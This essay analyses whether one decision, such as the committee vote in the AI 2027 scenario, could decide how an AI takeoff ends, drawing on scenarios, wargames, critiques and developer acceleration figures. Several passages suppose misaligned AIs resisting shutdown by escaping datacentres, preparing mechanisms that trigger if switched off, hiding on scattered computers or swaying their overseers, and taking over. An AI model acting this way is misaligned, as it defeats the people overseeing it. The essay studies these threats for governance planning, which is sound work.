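In one ending the new model is only slightly better. AI shares crash and investors leave, but the slower pace gives people time to adapt, and by 2029 AI is a cheap, ordinary tool. In the other ending the model is a large advance, and four months later a rival, OmniAI, has a comparable one. OmniAI normally publishes its models for anyone to download, and after a fierce internal argument it publishes this one too, with safeguards meant to stop people from retraining it for harmful purposes. Researchers break the safeguards in December 2027. Criminals then use the unrestricted copies for a wave of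 hacking, and OmniAI can't recall the model because it is already on the internet.

OmniAI's decision has several features of a decisive one. A single company makes it, its staff seriously consider the alternative, and nobody can reverse it. But the harm also requires choices by others. Governments decline to restrict published models because their public services have come to rely on them, and few organisations act on OmniAI's warning to improve their security. OmniAI also wouldn't have faced this choice if FrontierAI's training run had failed.

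In another of the scenarios, Big AI, power concentrates more gradually. Repeated crises over faked images and recordings push the United States towards restricting published models, investors prefer companies that keep their models private, and a few firms come to dominate. In one ending the firms' AI agents drive economic growth, and in the other even governments can't challenge the firms.

The Centre for Future Generations chose varied and thought-provoking scenarios so that policymakers could test their plans against them. The scenarios are weak evidence about how likely any of these endings is. But they show that a writer who begins with technical and economic conditions can produce plausible and very different futures without making them depend on a vote.

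### Intelligence Rising

A scenario writer decides both what one side does and how the others respond. In a simulation game, different people make those choices and can surprise the designer.

The largest published set of results comes from Intelligence Rising, a game about a race to build advanced AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and reported the results in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Two teams play governments and two play technology companies. On each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions and divides its research effort without knowing what the others are doing. A facilitator then works out the combined result of all the moves. Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 of the 43 included people with expert knowledge of AI development or policy.

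More than one team often reaches the most advanced level of AI on the final turn. Each then rolls dice to find out whether its system is safe, and the story ends badly if any of them is not. Under this rule, one careless team can do more harm than one careful team can do good. Suppose that three teams finish together and that each system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. The chance that all three are safe is

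0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51

One team can raise the chance of avoiding disaster only to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 by making its own system perfectly safe, but it can cut the chance to zero by building one that is certain to be unsafe. The numbers are invented, but the asymmetry holds whenever several projects finish together and one failure is enough for disaster. One team's decision to stop then improves the outcome much less than it would if that team were the only one.

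The players' behaviour also limits what one team can achieve. In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Last-minute negotiations usually failed to produce terms both governments could accept, and teams often broke the hasty agreements they did reach. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found that good endings almost always required coordination between teams that had strong reasons to compete. The chances were best when players recognised the problem early, built trust over years of game time and agreed on a treaty with strict verification.

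They also concluded that a well-resourced actor who understood the risks could make an unusually large difference. Such an actor might increase the danger by racing ahead, or reduce it by sharing safety research and bringing the others together. These helpful actions work largely by changing what other teams do. In early versions of the game, teams that neither did advanced AI research nor governed teams that did had little effect on the ending.

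Even after a successful treaty, a dice roll usually settled how the story ended. The designers included the roll to represent the difficulty of making AI safe and of governing it globally, so its influence is not a finding about the world. The games are better evidence about how people behave in a race than about how a race would end. The evidence is also limited because the three facilitators had helped design the game, judged the results of the players' moves, and later wrote up the patterns they remembered. They had completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games.

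### A committee that advises the President

The American research organisation RAND has run exercises built around a body similar to the committee in AI 2027. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a scenario called Two Moonshots. A companion report, also titled *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), covers four runs of another scenario, Robot Insurgency.

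In both, players play members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the senior officials who advise the American president on security. They face a crisis that is also a sign of larger changes to come from AI. In a meeting led by a simulated national security adviser, they work out what the crisis means for the country, discuss options their staffs have prepared, and recommend a course of action to the President.

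The committee in RAND's exercises only advises the President, who may reject its advice. Its choices also depend on the options staff present. Because the players' task is to make a recommendation, the exercises are much better suited to studying how officials would reach a decision under pressure than to showing whether that decision would change how a takeoff ended. Showing that would require playing out what happened after the President accepted or rejected the advice.

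### About a hundred endings

AI Futures Project has played out its own scenarios much more extensively. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group had run about 100 tabletop exercises. Most start a few months before AI automates AI research. Players represent governments, companies and the AIs, and they play six or seven turns covering about a year.

By the end of these games there are usually superintelligent AIs, and humans competing with one another have put them in charge of more and more. Whether this ends in disaster often depends on the person playing the AIs, who decides whether they are aligned. Misaligned AIs often take over. If the AIs are aligned, humans may do well, although they then have to worry about who controls the AIs. The most important choice in these games therefore represents a fact about the technology, which no president or company can change by order at that stage.

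Players in charge of countries do sometimes reverse course. Typically they let the race go on until something frightening happens, such as an AI escaping from a datacentre, and then cooperate to shut everything down. Kokotajlo said that this usually comes too late. In three or four games, most datacentres were off after the shutdown and an international group was planning a slower and safer restart, but at least one government had a secret project running on smuggled chips, and a rogue AI was hiding on scattered computers. Each of these games ran out of time before the players could find out who would win.

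One game shows that a warning may achieve little. AIs at several companies told everyone who would listen that they might not be able to align the next generation, and they recommended a pause. The players playing chief executives told them to go faster, saying that a rival would win otherwise.

About ten of the exercises assume at the start that the United States and China have informally agreed to something like Plan A, and these have gone much better on average. They are the closest any of the games come to testing a particular decision, because the starting point is otherwise similar. The test is still rough, because there have been few such games and assuming an agreement doesn't show how likely leaders are to reach one.

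Some of these games also went badly. In about two of them, the countries agreed to restrict compute but did not make research transparent. Few people could work with the AIs, so alignment made little progress over several years. A new American administration then removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over during the race that followed.

Kokotajlo also recalled a game in which the AIs were aligned but the American president used them to become a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping. Europe, other powers and many Americans tried to prevent this and apparently failed. One player's ambition did much to determine the ending, but only because the AIs obeyed that player. If the AIs had been misaligned, the president could not have produced a good ending alone.

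### Where each model places the choice

| Model | Who decides | What they decide | Is the choice enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 | A committee of ten | Whether to keep using a suspect AI | Almost enough for disaster, but far from enough for human control |
| AI Futures Project's AI 2040 | The American and Chinese governments | Whether to make a verified deal to slow down | No. The deal has to last, and regulators have to judge AIs correctly |
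| *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* | The American president | Whether to shut down a misaligned AI | No. Copies are already running elsewhere |
| Centre for Future Generations' Plateau | Two companies | Whether to attempt a huge training run, and later whether to publish a powerful model | No. The endings divide on whether the training run works |
| Intelligence Rising, as Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe it | Two governments and two companies | Whether to race or coordinate | One team can be enough for a bad ending, but a good one almost always needs several |
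| RAND's exercises | A committee of senior officials | What to recommend to the President | The exercises are not designed to test this |
| The exercises Kokotajlo described to 80,000 Hours | Governments, companies and the person playing the AIs | Whether to race, stop or make a deal, and whether the AIs are aligned | Rarely for the human players. A deal improves the odds but can still fail |

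## Can a scenario show that a decision would be decisive?

Many people who take AI 2027 seriously doubt that its two endings show anything about a real vote. Some critics think humans would probably lose control even after a vote to slow down, some think humans might keep control after a vote to race, and some doubt that a committee would ever get to choose.

### Who puts the fork there?

When a scenario branches at a committee vote, its outcome depends on that vote because the author chose to put the branch there. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have branched theirs at the theft of Agent-2, or at the experiment in which added noise improved Agent-4's work. Readers would then have been struck by the importance of espionage or of lucky experiments instead.

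Séb Krier, who works on AI policy, made a general complaint about AI 2040 and the deal it recommends, Plan A. He thinks it is not very hard to design a scenario that implicitly favours one outcome, and that readers then have to argue within the framework on offer. The scenario's team quotes him at length in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* (2026). A reader commented on an AI Futures Project post that any concrete scenario settles, without argument, who may decide, who can override them and who will comply without being forced.

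The AI 2040 team replies that a coherent scenario is very difficult to write, whatever outcome its author favours. The team often wrote up ideas it liked, then found that they contradicted another part of the story and had to drop one or the other. This is a good answer to the charge that an author can make anything happen in a scenario. But consistency only limits what can follow from a fork, and an author could write an equally consistent story with the fork somewhere else.

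Another solution is to leave the decision out of the scenarios. The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (June 2026) combines six critical uncertainties in different ways to produce five futures. None includes a policy response from the British government, so officials can test a policy in each. They would have more reason to call a decision important if it changed the ending in all five futures than if it mattered in only one. They would still have to judge for themselves what the decision would do.

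### Detail and the conjunction fallacy

Adding detail to a story can make it more convincing, but it can't make it more probable. For any two events A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A) ≤ P(A)

because P(B | A), the probability of B if A happens, is never more than 1.

In 1983, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known evidence that people get this wrong. They told 142 undergraduates about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who was active in the feminist movement. Eighty-five per cent chose the feminist bank teller. That answer cannot be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called the mistake the conjunction fallacy.

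Another of their experiments is closer to scenario writing. They ran it in 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the probability that, in the same year, the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would completely suspend relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone and 0.47 per cent for both events. The estimate for the longer story was more than three times as high, presumably because the invasion gave the participants a reason for the suspension.

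The idea that one decision might settle the future is hard to picture in the abstract, but AI 2027 makes it easy by supplying details such as a whistleblower, a subpoena and a 6–4 vote. Sarma and colleagues report sceptics' objection that a string of individually plausible steps can add up to an implausible whole. Brookings' *Rise of the futurists* (2020) also warns that planners who work from a single scenario are more likely to anchor, basing all their later estimates on the first.

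The AI Futures Project concedes much of this in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, its main defence of the method. The paper acknowledges that people who have written out a future in great detail may overrate its chances because they can imagine it so easily. It suggests that anchoring is perhaps the biggest risk of writing a scenario. The project's remedy is to write many scenarios, with different starting conditions and branch points.

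A further reply is that the story need not come true as written. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), points out that a scenario without any unlikely events would be even less likely than one with some. Real history, told in the same detail beforehand, would also have looked absurdly improbable. The relevant probability is that some small body will face a choice like the committee's. This must be higher than the probability of AI 2027 itself, but reading one such scenario gives little idea of how much higher.

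### The smoothest path

Max Harms, writing for MIRI in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth" because its method was to ask repeatedly what would most plausibly happen next. He compares this to the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting a project to go as planned because no particular mishap seems likely. Wars, tariffs and scandals could all intervene, and he expects such surprises to slow AI down more than they speed it up.

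Suppose a project has ten stages, each with an 80 per cent chance of finishing on time and a 20 per cent chance of a six-month delay. The most likely history is the one with no delays, and an author who always chose the most likely next step would write that one. But its probability is about 11 per cent (0.8^10 ≈ 0.11), and the average total delay is a year.

A year's delay would matter because it would move the committee's vote from October 2027 to October 2028, in the last weeks of a presidential election campaign. By then, the members might have better evidence or a smaller lead, or they might have changed jobs. Harms admires the scenario and doesn't think his objection discredits it. He thinks it is more likely than any other single story, but too fast to be typical.

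### How much luck is too much?

Harms found "wildly optimistic miracles" in the slowdown ending of AI 2027, and he considers the race ending the scenario's only realistic path. Most of his doubts are about people. He thinks leaders who are used to managing humans would respond to a misaligned AI by asking for better oversight, when the danger called for a fundamentally different kind of mind. If the United States and China both paused, he expects that enthusiasts would take models to other countries and start again. He also finds it hard to believe that the 2028 election would pass with so little partisan conflict.

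Harms acknowledges that the team did not intend the slowdown ending to be realistic, and he approves of exercises in hope if they are labeled as such. Mowshowitz compares the ending to a "hail mary pass", a losing American football team's desperate long throw. On this reading, the ending shows only that a good outcome is possible in theory.

AI 2040 attracted the same complaint. Mowshowitz quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that he first thought Plan A was unrealistic because too many unlikely things had to go right. Hobbhahn then decided that the problem was very hard and that this was the best plan available. Any successful route out of a desperate situation will include some luck, so a scenario that depends on luck may still describe the best choice.

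But the best choice need not be decisive. If the chance of lasting human control were 5 per cent after a vote to slow down and 1 per cent after a vote to race, slowing down would make control five times as likely. But D, the gap between the two chances, would be only 0.04, and humans would probably lose control either way. Someone who accepts everything Harms says about miracles should therefore still want the committee to slow down, but expect much less from its vote.

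### Would the AI leave the committee free to choose?

In AI 2027, Agent-4 guards its own company's network, yet it waits while ten people discuss whether to stop using it. Harms expects such an AI to have read AI 2027, foreseen the risk of a shutdown and prepared for it. It might escape from its datacentres, or set up a mechanism that takes effect if anyone switches it off. It might also campaign to be recognised as a person. Harms suggests that India, Russia or Saudi Arabia would gladly host it in return for its help.

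When a reader raised a similar objection in an online forum, Kokotajlo took it seriously but gave several reasons why the committee might still be free to act. The AI's abilities could be uneven, making it brilliant at research but much weaker at corporate politics. The committee might decide out of its sight and cut off its shared memory before it could react. Trying to escape while already under investigation would have been extremely risky for the AI. If it did talk its way out of trouble, the result would look like the race ending, so the objection may count only against the slowdown. Kokotajlo added that players in the team's wargames had not tried the strategies the reader suggested.

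The reader answered that waiting is also risky for the AI if there is a real chance that the committee will vote for a shutdown. This is the hardest part of the objection to answer. The more likely a shutdown is, the more reason the AI has to act first, and waiting makes sense only if it expects the committee to vote against a shutdown.

This doesn't necessarily make D small, because D compares what would happen after each vote, but it does affect the other half of the definition of a decisive decision, that the choice could have gone either way. Suppose D is 0.34, but the AI's influence over the members and their evidence leaves only a 5 per cent chance of a vote to slow down. A committee that can choose then raises the chance of human control by less than 2 percentage points (0.05 × 0.34 = 0.017), compared with one that always votes to continue.

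### The missing companies

OpenBrain's only serious competitor in AI 2027 is Chinese. Harms calls it "very wrong" to imagine a single front-runner at least three months ahead of everyone else. He describes OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as close together and expects them to stay close because researchers change jobs, talk at parties and publish results.

In an online response, Gatlen quotes an answer from Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario. Alexander says that most industries have a technological leader, even if it is only a few months ahead, and that an intelligence explosion would be so fast that a small lead in time would become a big gap in capability. Gatlen finds this inconsistent because if small leads become enormous gaps, DeepCent should have fallen far behind too, and if DeepCent can keep up, the absence of Anthropic and Google DeepMind needs explaining.

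The field is crowded partly because DeepCent stole a model, but Gatlen gives other reasons to expect this. American rivals could learn from OpenBrain's released models and former staff. Top researchers are scarce, and no company can quickly hire enough of them to get far ahead. Google, Meta and xAI also have political influence, which would make it awkward for a president to favour one company or merge them all.

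The AI Futures Project has moved towards its critics on this. AI 2040 does not assume that the front-runner has a large lead, and another of the project's later scenarios gives OpenBrain close American rivals. Adding companies changes what the committee's vote can do, because each company decides for itself whether to continue. Someone at another company might also notice a misaligned AI, or build one that people could trust.

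### Defences that stand still

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin criticizes the race ending in *My response to AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo (2025) reposted with his own comments as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. Buterin describes a scenario in which "the entire future of our civilization" hinges on how superhuman AI turns out. He objects that the leading AI's power grows enormously while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays roughly the same. In the scenario, cures for cancer and even ageing arrive by 2029, so the world ought to be harder to wipe out with a biological weapon.

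If Buterin is right, a vote to race is less likely to end in loss of human control than AI 2027 suggests. If better defences raised the chance of human control after such a vote from 1 to 20 per cent, and the chance after a vote to slow down stayed at 35 per cent, D, the difference between the two, would fall from 0.34 to 0.15. Harms's argument also lowers D, but by reducing the chance of human control after a vote to slow down.

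The scenario contains a possible answer to Buterin's argument. By the time the weapon appears, misaligned AIs are running the economy and advising both armies, so they would probably control any new defences too. His argument is more persuasive for a world in which several independent groups have capable AIs they can trust, which is another reason the missing companies matter.

Whether a decision would be decisive also depends on how progress accelerates. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin said that if every AI grows exponentially, the ratios of power between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, whoever is slightly ahead gets further ahead. In the worst case, one developer discovers a "magic leap", such as nanotechnology, and uses it to find all the other improvements first.

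The effect of a lead can be put in a formula. If capability doubles at a steady rate, then

gap = 2^(lead ÷ doubling time)

If capability doubles every two months, a leader with a two-month lead is always twice as capable as the follower. The same lead would mean a fourfold gap if the doubling time fell to one month, and a sixteenfold gap if it fell to half a month. Defenders two months behind might cope with a twofold gap but be helpless against a sixteenfold one. Much of the disaster the scenario describes therefore follows from the rate of progress it assumes.

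### Selective optimism

The AI researcher Richard Ngo helped critique Plan A while the team was writing it, and later called it an optimistic forecast in his essay *Selective Optimism*. According to Mowshowitz, Ngo complains that readers can't easily tell which parts of the story are goals and which are there for realism. Krier similarly objects that such stories blur description, prediction and recommendation, and that their detail can create a "false sense of coherence".

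The AI 2040 team admits it would have liked to do better here. It wrote a supplement on the plan's assumptions partly to separate the two, but considers some blurring unavoidable in this format. It argues that the alternatives are worse, because most AI policy papers avoid making any real claims about the future. Mowshowitz agrees that an author who tells a story has to choose one path, and that having no stories would be worse.

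The effect of one decision is hard to measure in a scenario when later decisions also shape the ending. In AI 2040, the American government chooses the deal and then makes good choices for more than a decade. The short accounts of the other plans don't include a similar series of good choices. A reader who compares the endings may therefore credit the deal with the effects of those later choices. To isolate the deal's effect, an author would have to give every plan equally wise or equally foolish leaders.

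An optimistic scenario can leave a lot unsettled, as a dispute over Plan A shows. Under the plan, the two countries can destroy each other's most valuable computing hardware if the deal breaks down. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no procedure for settling disagreements before that point, and asks whether the idea is to have "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". The AI Futures Project replied that its team had debated how much structure to impose and would welcome a better design, but that research transparency and the mutual threat would be a significant improvement even without one. That may be true, but a good outcome would then depend on negotiators repeatedly solving problems that nobody yet knows how to solve.

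### Plans that fail when written out

The argument for writing scenarios anyway is that faults are hard to see in a vague plan. *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* proposes testing a policy by writing a plausible story in which it makes the world better, and repeatedly asking what happens next. If the writer can't finish the story, the policy may have an important fault.

Some proposals sound unobjectionable but contain few specifics. Someone can call for "democratic, multinational development" of advanced AI, for example, without knowing what anybody would actually do. Other proposals rest on a bad analogy to earlier waves of automation. Governments responded to those with retraining, which works only if there are jobs that the machines can't also learn.

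Beating China to advanced AI is the aim that holds up worst when we ask what happens next. *Scenario Scrutiny* quotes the writer Gwern, who supposes that America wins by a year and asks what it would do with that year. It might sabotage the Chinese programme, sell China a licence, or enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Each option leads to a different future, and the slogan about winning doesn't help in choosing among them.

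Writing the story out also exposes wishful thinking about how other people will act. The recommended check is to ask whether the world is in equilibrium, meaning that every actor has already done what best serves its interests. A reader objected that real leaders, Donald Trump in particular, often act on ego or whim. One of the scenario writers replied for the AI Futures Project that the check is a test of plans, not a theory of how the world works. A plan that depends on a president behaving irrationally might still be sound, but its author should explain why the president would behave in that particular way.

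The method's inventors changed their own real-world policy priorities as a result of using it. While planning AI 2040, they wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before AI could do the best human coder's job. They then realised that a robust agreement would need verification technology, much of which did not exist, so they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it.

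*Scenario Scrutiny* also applies the test to the choice in AI 2027. Some people hope that making AI companies legally liable for harm will keep them careful. Liability might prevent some risky product releases, but it would do little to help OpenBrain's committee, which must either trust an AI it suspects or give up its lead to China. Supporters of liability can reply that they have a different danger in mind, or that they claimed only a modest benefit. Either way, they have to explain which future they are planning for. Sarma and colleagues report that defenders of the method value it for a similar reason, because critics of a detailed forecast have to identify the step they find implausible.

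AI Futures Project compares a scenario to the blueprint a builder submits with a bid. A good blueprint doesn't justify awarding the contract, but nobody should hire a builder who can't produce one. Its response to Krier cites the Normandy invasion, which quickly departed from its plans but would have been hopeless without them. Scott Alexander adds on Astral Codex Ten that the team intends Plan A as a minimum standard. A politician with another proposal should be able to describe where it leads and show that the outcome is at least as good.

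### The two endings nobody wrote

A vote with two options and two possible outcomes allows four stories, and AI 2027 contains two of them.

| | Humans keep control | Humans lose control |
|---|---|---|
| The committee votes to slow down | The slowdown ending | Not written |
| The committee votes to continue | Not written | The race ending |

If both endings are coherent, they show that humans could keep control after slowing down and could lose it after continuing. But D depends on how often each choice leads to each outcome. If humans kept control 2 per cent of the time after either vote, both endings would still be possible and D would be zero.

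The missing stories are plausible. In Lifland's later estimates for roughly this choice, misaligned AI still takes over in 60 per cent of cases where the leading company slows down, and does not take over in 25 per cent of cases where the companies race. His numbers may be wrong, but they come from his judgment about many possible futures and could not be derived from the two endings. *Scenario Scrutiny* acknowledges this limitation. It notes that it would be awkward to write that the United States nationalises AI "with 38% probability", so a scenario picks one path and presents confident and doubtful guesses in the same way.

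A scenario can provide a list of requirements, such as the ten steps that have to follow the vote in the slowdown ending. Forecasters can then estimate the probability of each requirement twice, first assuming that the committee slows down and then assuming that it doesn't. Sarma and colleagues suggest combining such paired forecasts with scenario planning. *Scenario Scrutiny* has a rougher test for modest policies, which also works for votes. The forecaster imagines a future in which the policy makes the difference, then asks how much the most likely story had to change to get there.

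Some uses of a scenario don't require knowing its probability. Sarma and colleagues point out that defence planners prepare for dangerous contingencies without first agreeing on how likely they are. A developer could do the same with AI 2027 by deciding now who has the authority to shut down a suspect model, and by making sure that the order would not have to pass through a network the model defends.

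## Will there be a decisive moment at all?

A committee can make a decisive choice only if it meets while the outcome is still open. In AI 2027, that period runs from September 2027, when evidence against Agent-4 emerges, to about the end of the year. Many people expect no such period. Some think AI will change the world too slowly for any one meeting to matter much, and others think humans could lose control without anyone deciding anything.

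### Progress between two meetings

Boards and committees meet on a calendar, and the faster AI research moves, the more happens between one meeting and the next:

progress between meetings = time between meetings × progress multiplier

Agent-4's multiplier of about 50 means a year of algorithmic progress every week, so a committee that met monthly would have more than four years of progress to catch up on at each meeting. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that getting from researcher-level to vastly superhuman AI would take nineteen years of unaided human research. At Agent-4's pace, that would take about 20 weeks, and the committee would meet four or five times. If the same progress took ten years, the committee would meet 120 times.

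Extra meetings are extra chances to change course, which weakens the effect of any one vote. Suppose that each later meeting has a probability q of switching from the current course to the other one, and that the outcome depends on which course is in force when the options finally close. After n further meetings, the effect of the original vote is

D after n meetings = D × (1 − 2q)^n

If q is 50 per cent, each meeting is a coin toss and the original vote has no effect. In AI 2027, the October vote stays reversible for about two months. If D starts at the earlier illustrative figure of 0.34 and q is 10 per cent, two more monthly meetings reduce D to 0.22. If everything took ten times as long, there would be twenty more meetings, and D would fall below 0.01.

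This depends heavily on how readily the committee changes its mind. If q were only 1 per cent, D would still be about 0.23 after twenty meetings. Members who keep hearing the same evidence from the same advisers may repeat their mistake every month. Further meetings also give the committee chances to abandon a good vote as well as correct a bad one.

At the other extreme, a takeoff could be too fast for meetings to matter. If AI went from human level to superintelligence in an afternoon, the chance to act would pass before decision-makers could meet, and the outcome would depend on the safeguards already in place. A vote like the one in AI 2027 has the most effect at an intermediate speed, when there is time for one meeting but not many more.

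### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing an AI method, turning it into a useful product, and getting people and organisations to adopt it. A new method can raise a model's test scores overnight, but a hospital that wants to use the model still has to check that it is safe, reorganise the work around it and settle who is responsible for its mistakes. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where errors are most dangerous.

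They also separate intelligence from power, arguing that even a very clever AI can do little unless people give it the means. They expect organisations to keep control by fairly ordinary methods, such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access, and think supervising AI will become a large part of human work. On this view, thousands of companies, regulators, courts and professions each control a small part of what AI does. A developer's committee could make a bad mistake, but many others would have time to notice and respond, so D would be small.

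Narayanan and Kapoor recommend making society more resilient, and warn that restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations would create single points of failure. A government that expected one body's decision to be decisive might respond by concentrating AI in that body's hands, and so make it decisive.

This view and AI 2027 differ less than they seem to. In a joint essay for the magazine *Asterisk* later in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with Kokotajlo, Lifland and others that AI will be a normal technology until it can match humans at practically all mental work, and that such an AI would not be normal if it arrived soon. They also agreed that governments should watch for a secret intelligence explosion. They still disagreed about whether AI is likely to reach that level soon.

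People also disagree about what a superintelligence could do. In a reaction to AI 2040 that Mowshowitz quotes, the journalist Timothy B. Lee described a gulf between people like himself and "those who think superintelligence implies near-omnipotence", and said each side finds the other's intuition baffling. If Lee's side is right, even a very fast takeoff inside one company would leave most of the world's important decisions with those who make them now.

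### Losing influence without a vote

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, is more pessimistic than Narayanan and Kapoor but equally doubtful that there will be a single decisive moment. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to respond to what people want, even if laws and elections stay the same. A government that lives on oil revenue can already ignore its citizens more easily than one that depends on their taxes.

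Each step can be sensible for whoever takes it. A bank lets AI approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes, and a ministry lets AI draft regulations because a rival country's ministry already does. None of this requires an AI that plots against humans. The changes reinforce each other, because companies that depend less on workers can use their money to press for laws that suit them, and those laws speed up the replacement of workers.

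If each of 200 such steps reduces people's influence over the future by 1 per cent of whatever remains, they end up with about 13 per cent of their original influence (0.99^200 ≈ 0.13). Yet no single step has a D above 0.01, and even that may overstate the importance of each organisation's choice. If a bank that refuses to automate loses its customers to one that automates, its refusal changes only which bank takes the step.

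The gradual loss of human control that Kulveit and colleagues describe is a real alternative to a decisive vote, but such a vote is still possible. A legislature could pass an early law reserving certain decisions for people, which might prevent many of the later steps at once. AI systems that really served their users might also warn them about what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is most worrying if competition keeps people from acting on that warning.

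### Six conditions for a fast catastrophe

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, supposes that a developer reaches superintelligence very quickly and asks what else would have to be true for the AI to gain catastrophic power within minutes to a couple of weeks. The argument has six parts.

1. A superintelligent AI exists.
2. It either has the knowledge it needs from the start or has to acquire it.
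3. If it has to acquire the knowledge, it can do so quickly.
4. It can quickly turn the knowledge into control of something dangerous.
5. The knowledge and control together are enough to cause a catastrophe.
6. The AI, or someone using it, does so quickly.

Luuk describes three routes through these conditions. In one, a dangerous system already exists and only a weak authorisation check protects it. In another, everything the AI needs is digital, so it can learn by trial and error at the speed of a computer. The last route requires a new physical technology, and Luuk thinks the third condition fails here because experiments take time however intelligent the experimenter is. For example, physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but detected it only in 2012.

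Luuk also estimates how much intelligence speeds up discovery. The model gives each AI a probability β of picking the most productive idea to test next; otherwise, it picks at random. If a fraction r of the available ideas would work, an AI with a high β is faster than one with a low β by a factor of

M = [β_high + (1 − β_high) × r] ÷ [β_low + (1 − β_low) × r]

With β at 0.9 for one AI and 0.1 for the other, M is about 1.7 when half the ideas would work and 4.8 when a tenth of them would. M can never exceed 9, the ratio of the two values of β. Choosing well what to test helps most when good ideas are rare, but an AI still has to run the tests. In Luuk's simulations, an AI that always picked the best idea needed 9.4 units of time in a digital setting and 902 in a physical one, where each test took a hundred times as long.

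The simulations are weak evidence on the main point because, in the model, the length of a test doesn't depend on intelligence. A better scientist can often think of a quicker experiment. Luuk acknowledges that the model also leaves out competition and how discoveries build on each other. Slow experiments obstruct only one of the three routes, and Luuk accepts that a digital catastrophe could be fast.

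Luuk's result on chokepoints, where the AI needs somebody's authorisation before it can continue, is more useful to a committee. In the digital simulations, adding chokepoints cut a superintelligent AI's speed advantage over an ordinary one from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. Each chokepoint is a small decision by a person or body that can refuse, so a world with many of them depends less on any one committee. Luuk warns that companies have commercial reasons to remove these checks because they cause delay. The decision to remove one might then matter more than a later, more dramatic vote.

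The race ending of AI 2027 shows why a slow physical buildup doesn't guarantee that humans can still change course. The AIs need more than two years to build their robots and factories, but humans don't use that time to stop them, because the AIs are already advising nearly everyone who could order it.

### Many decisions in quick succession

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a fast takeoff but doubt that one choice will determine its outcome. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, they point out that research would speed up unevenly, with mathematics and computer science moving faster than drug development or particle physics, and that human institutions would hardly speed up at all. They compare this to living through the past century's technological change with everybody awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

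Their example of a slow institution is the American Food and Drug Administration, which held a key meeting on Pfizer's Covid vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least fifteen days ahead. At Agent-4's pace, two years of progress would happen during the notice period alone.

Different bodies would make the many decisions in such a period, including who may claim resources in space, and some decisions could not wait. For instance, MacAskill and Moorhouse think an agreement to share power after human-level AI arrives is feasible only if people work on it before the explosion begins. High speed therefore makes each decision more consequential and increases the number of decisions to be made.

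Someone who believes in a decisive vote can accept all this and still argue that some decisions matter more than others. If humans lose control to a misaligned AI, they also lose the chance to decide about space or digital minds.

### What the developers' own figures show

People who expect a fast takeoff answer Narayanan and Kapoor's point about slow adoption by saying that an intelligence explosion needs only one early adopter, the developer itself, and that developers are adopting their own tools very quickly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reported 3.1 eight-hour days of work by AI agents for every day worked by a person in the company's research organisation. Fewer researchers came to the office hours that several teams held to help with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. By October, the average had reached 5.7 agent days per researcher, according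 to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

Outside evaluators have begun to measure the acceleration of AI R&D. Staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent eleven weeks working inside Anthropic and reported their findings in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

| Measurement | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|
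| Two-to-four-hour research tasks that OpenAI's agents complete unaided | 23% (March 2026) | 46% (October 2026) |
| The same for four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% (March 2026) | 35% (October 2026) |
| Share of Anthropic's AI research and development that its model Claude leads | Under 1% (February 2026) | 26% (August 2026) |
| METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic's models improve on benchmarks | 1 (March 2024 to October 2025) | 1.9 (since October 2025) |

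All four figures have risen steeply, as someone expecting a fast takeoff would predict, but each needs careful interpretation. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks at OpenAI changed between March and October, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate. Results also vary widely around the average. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents failed at 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the work of running a finished model.

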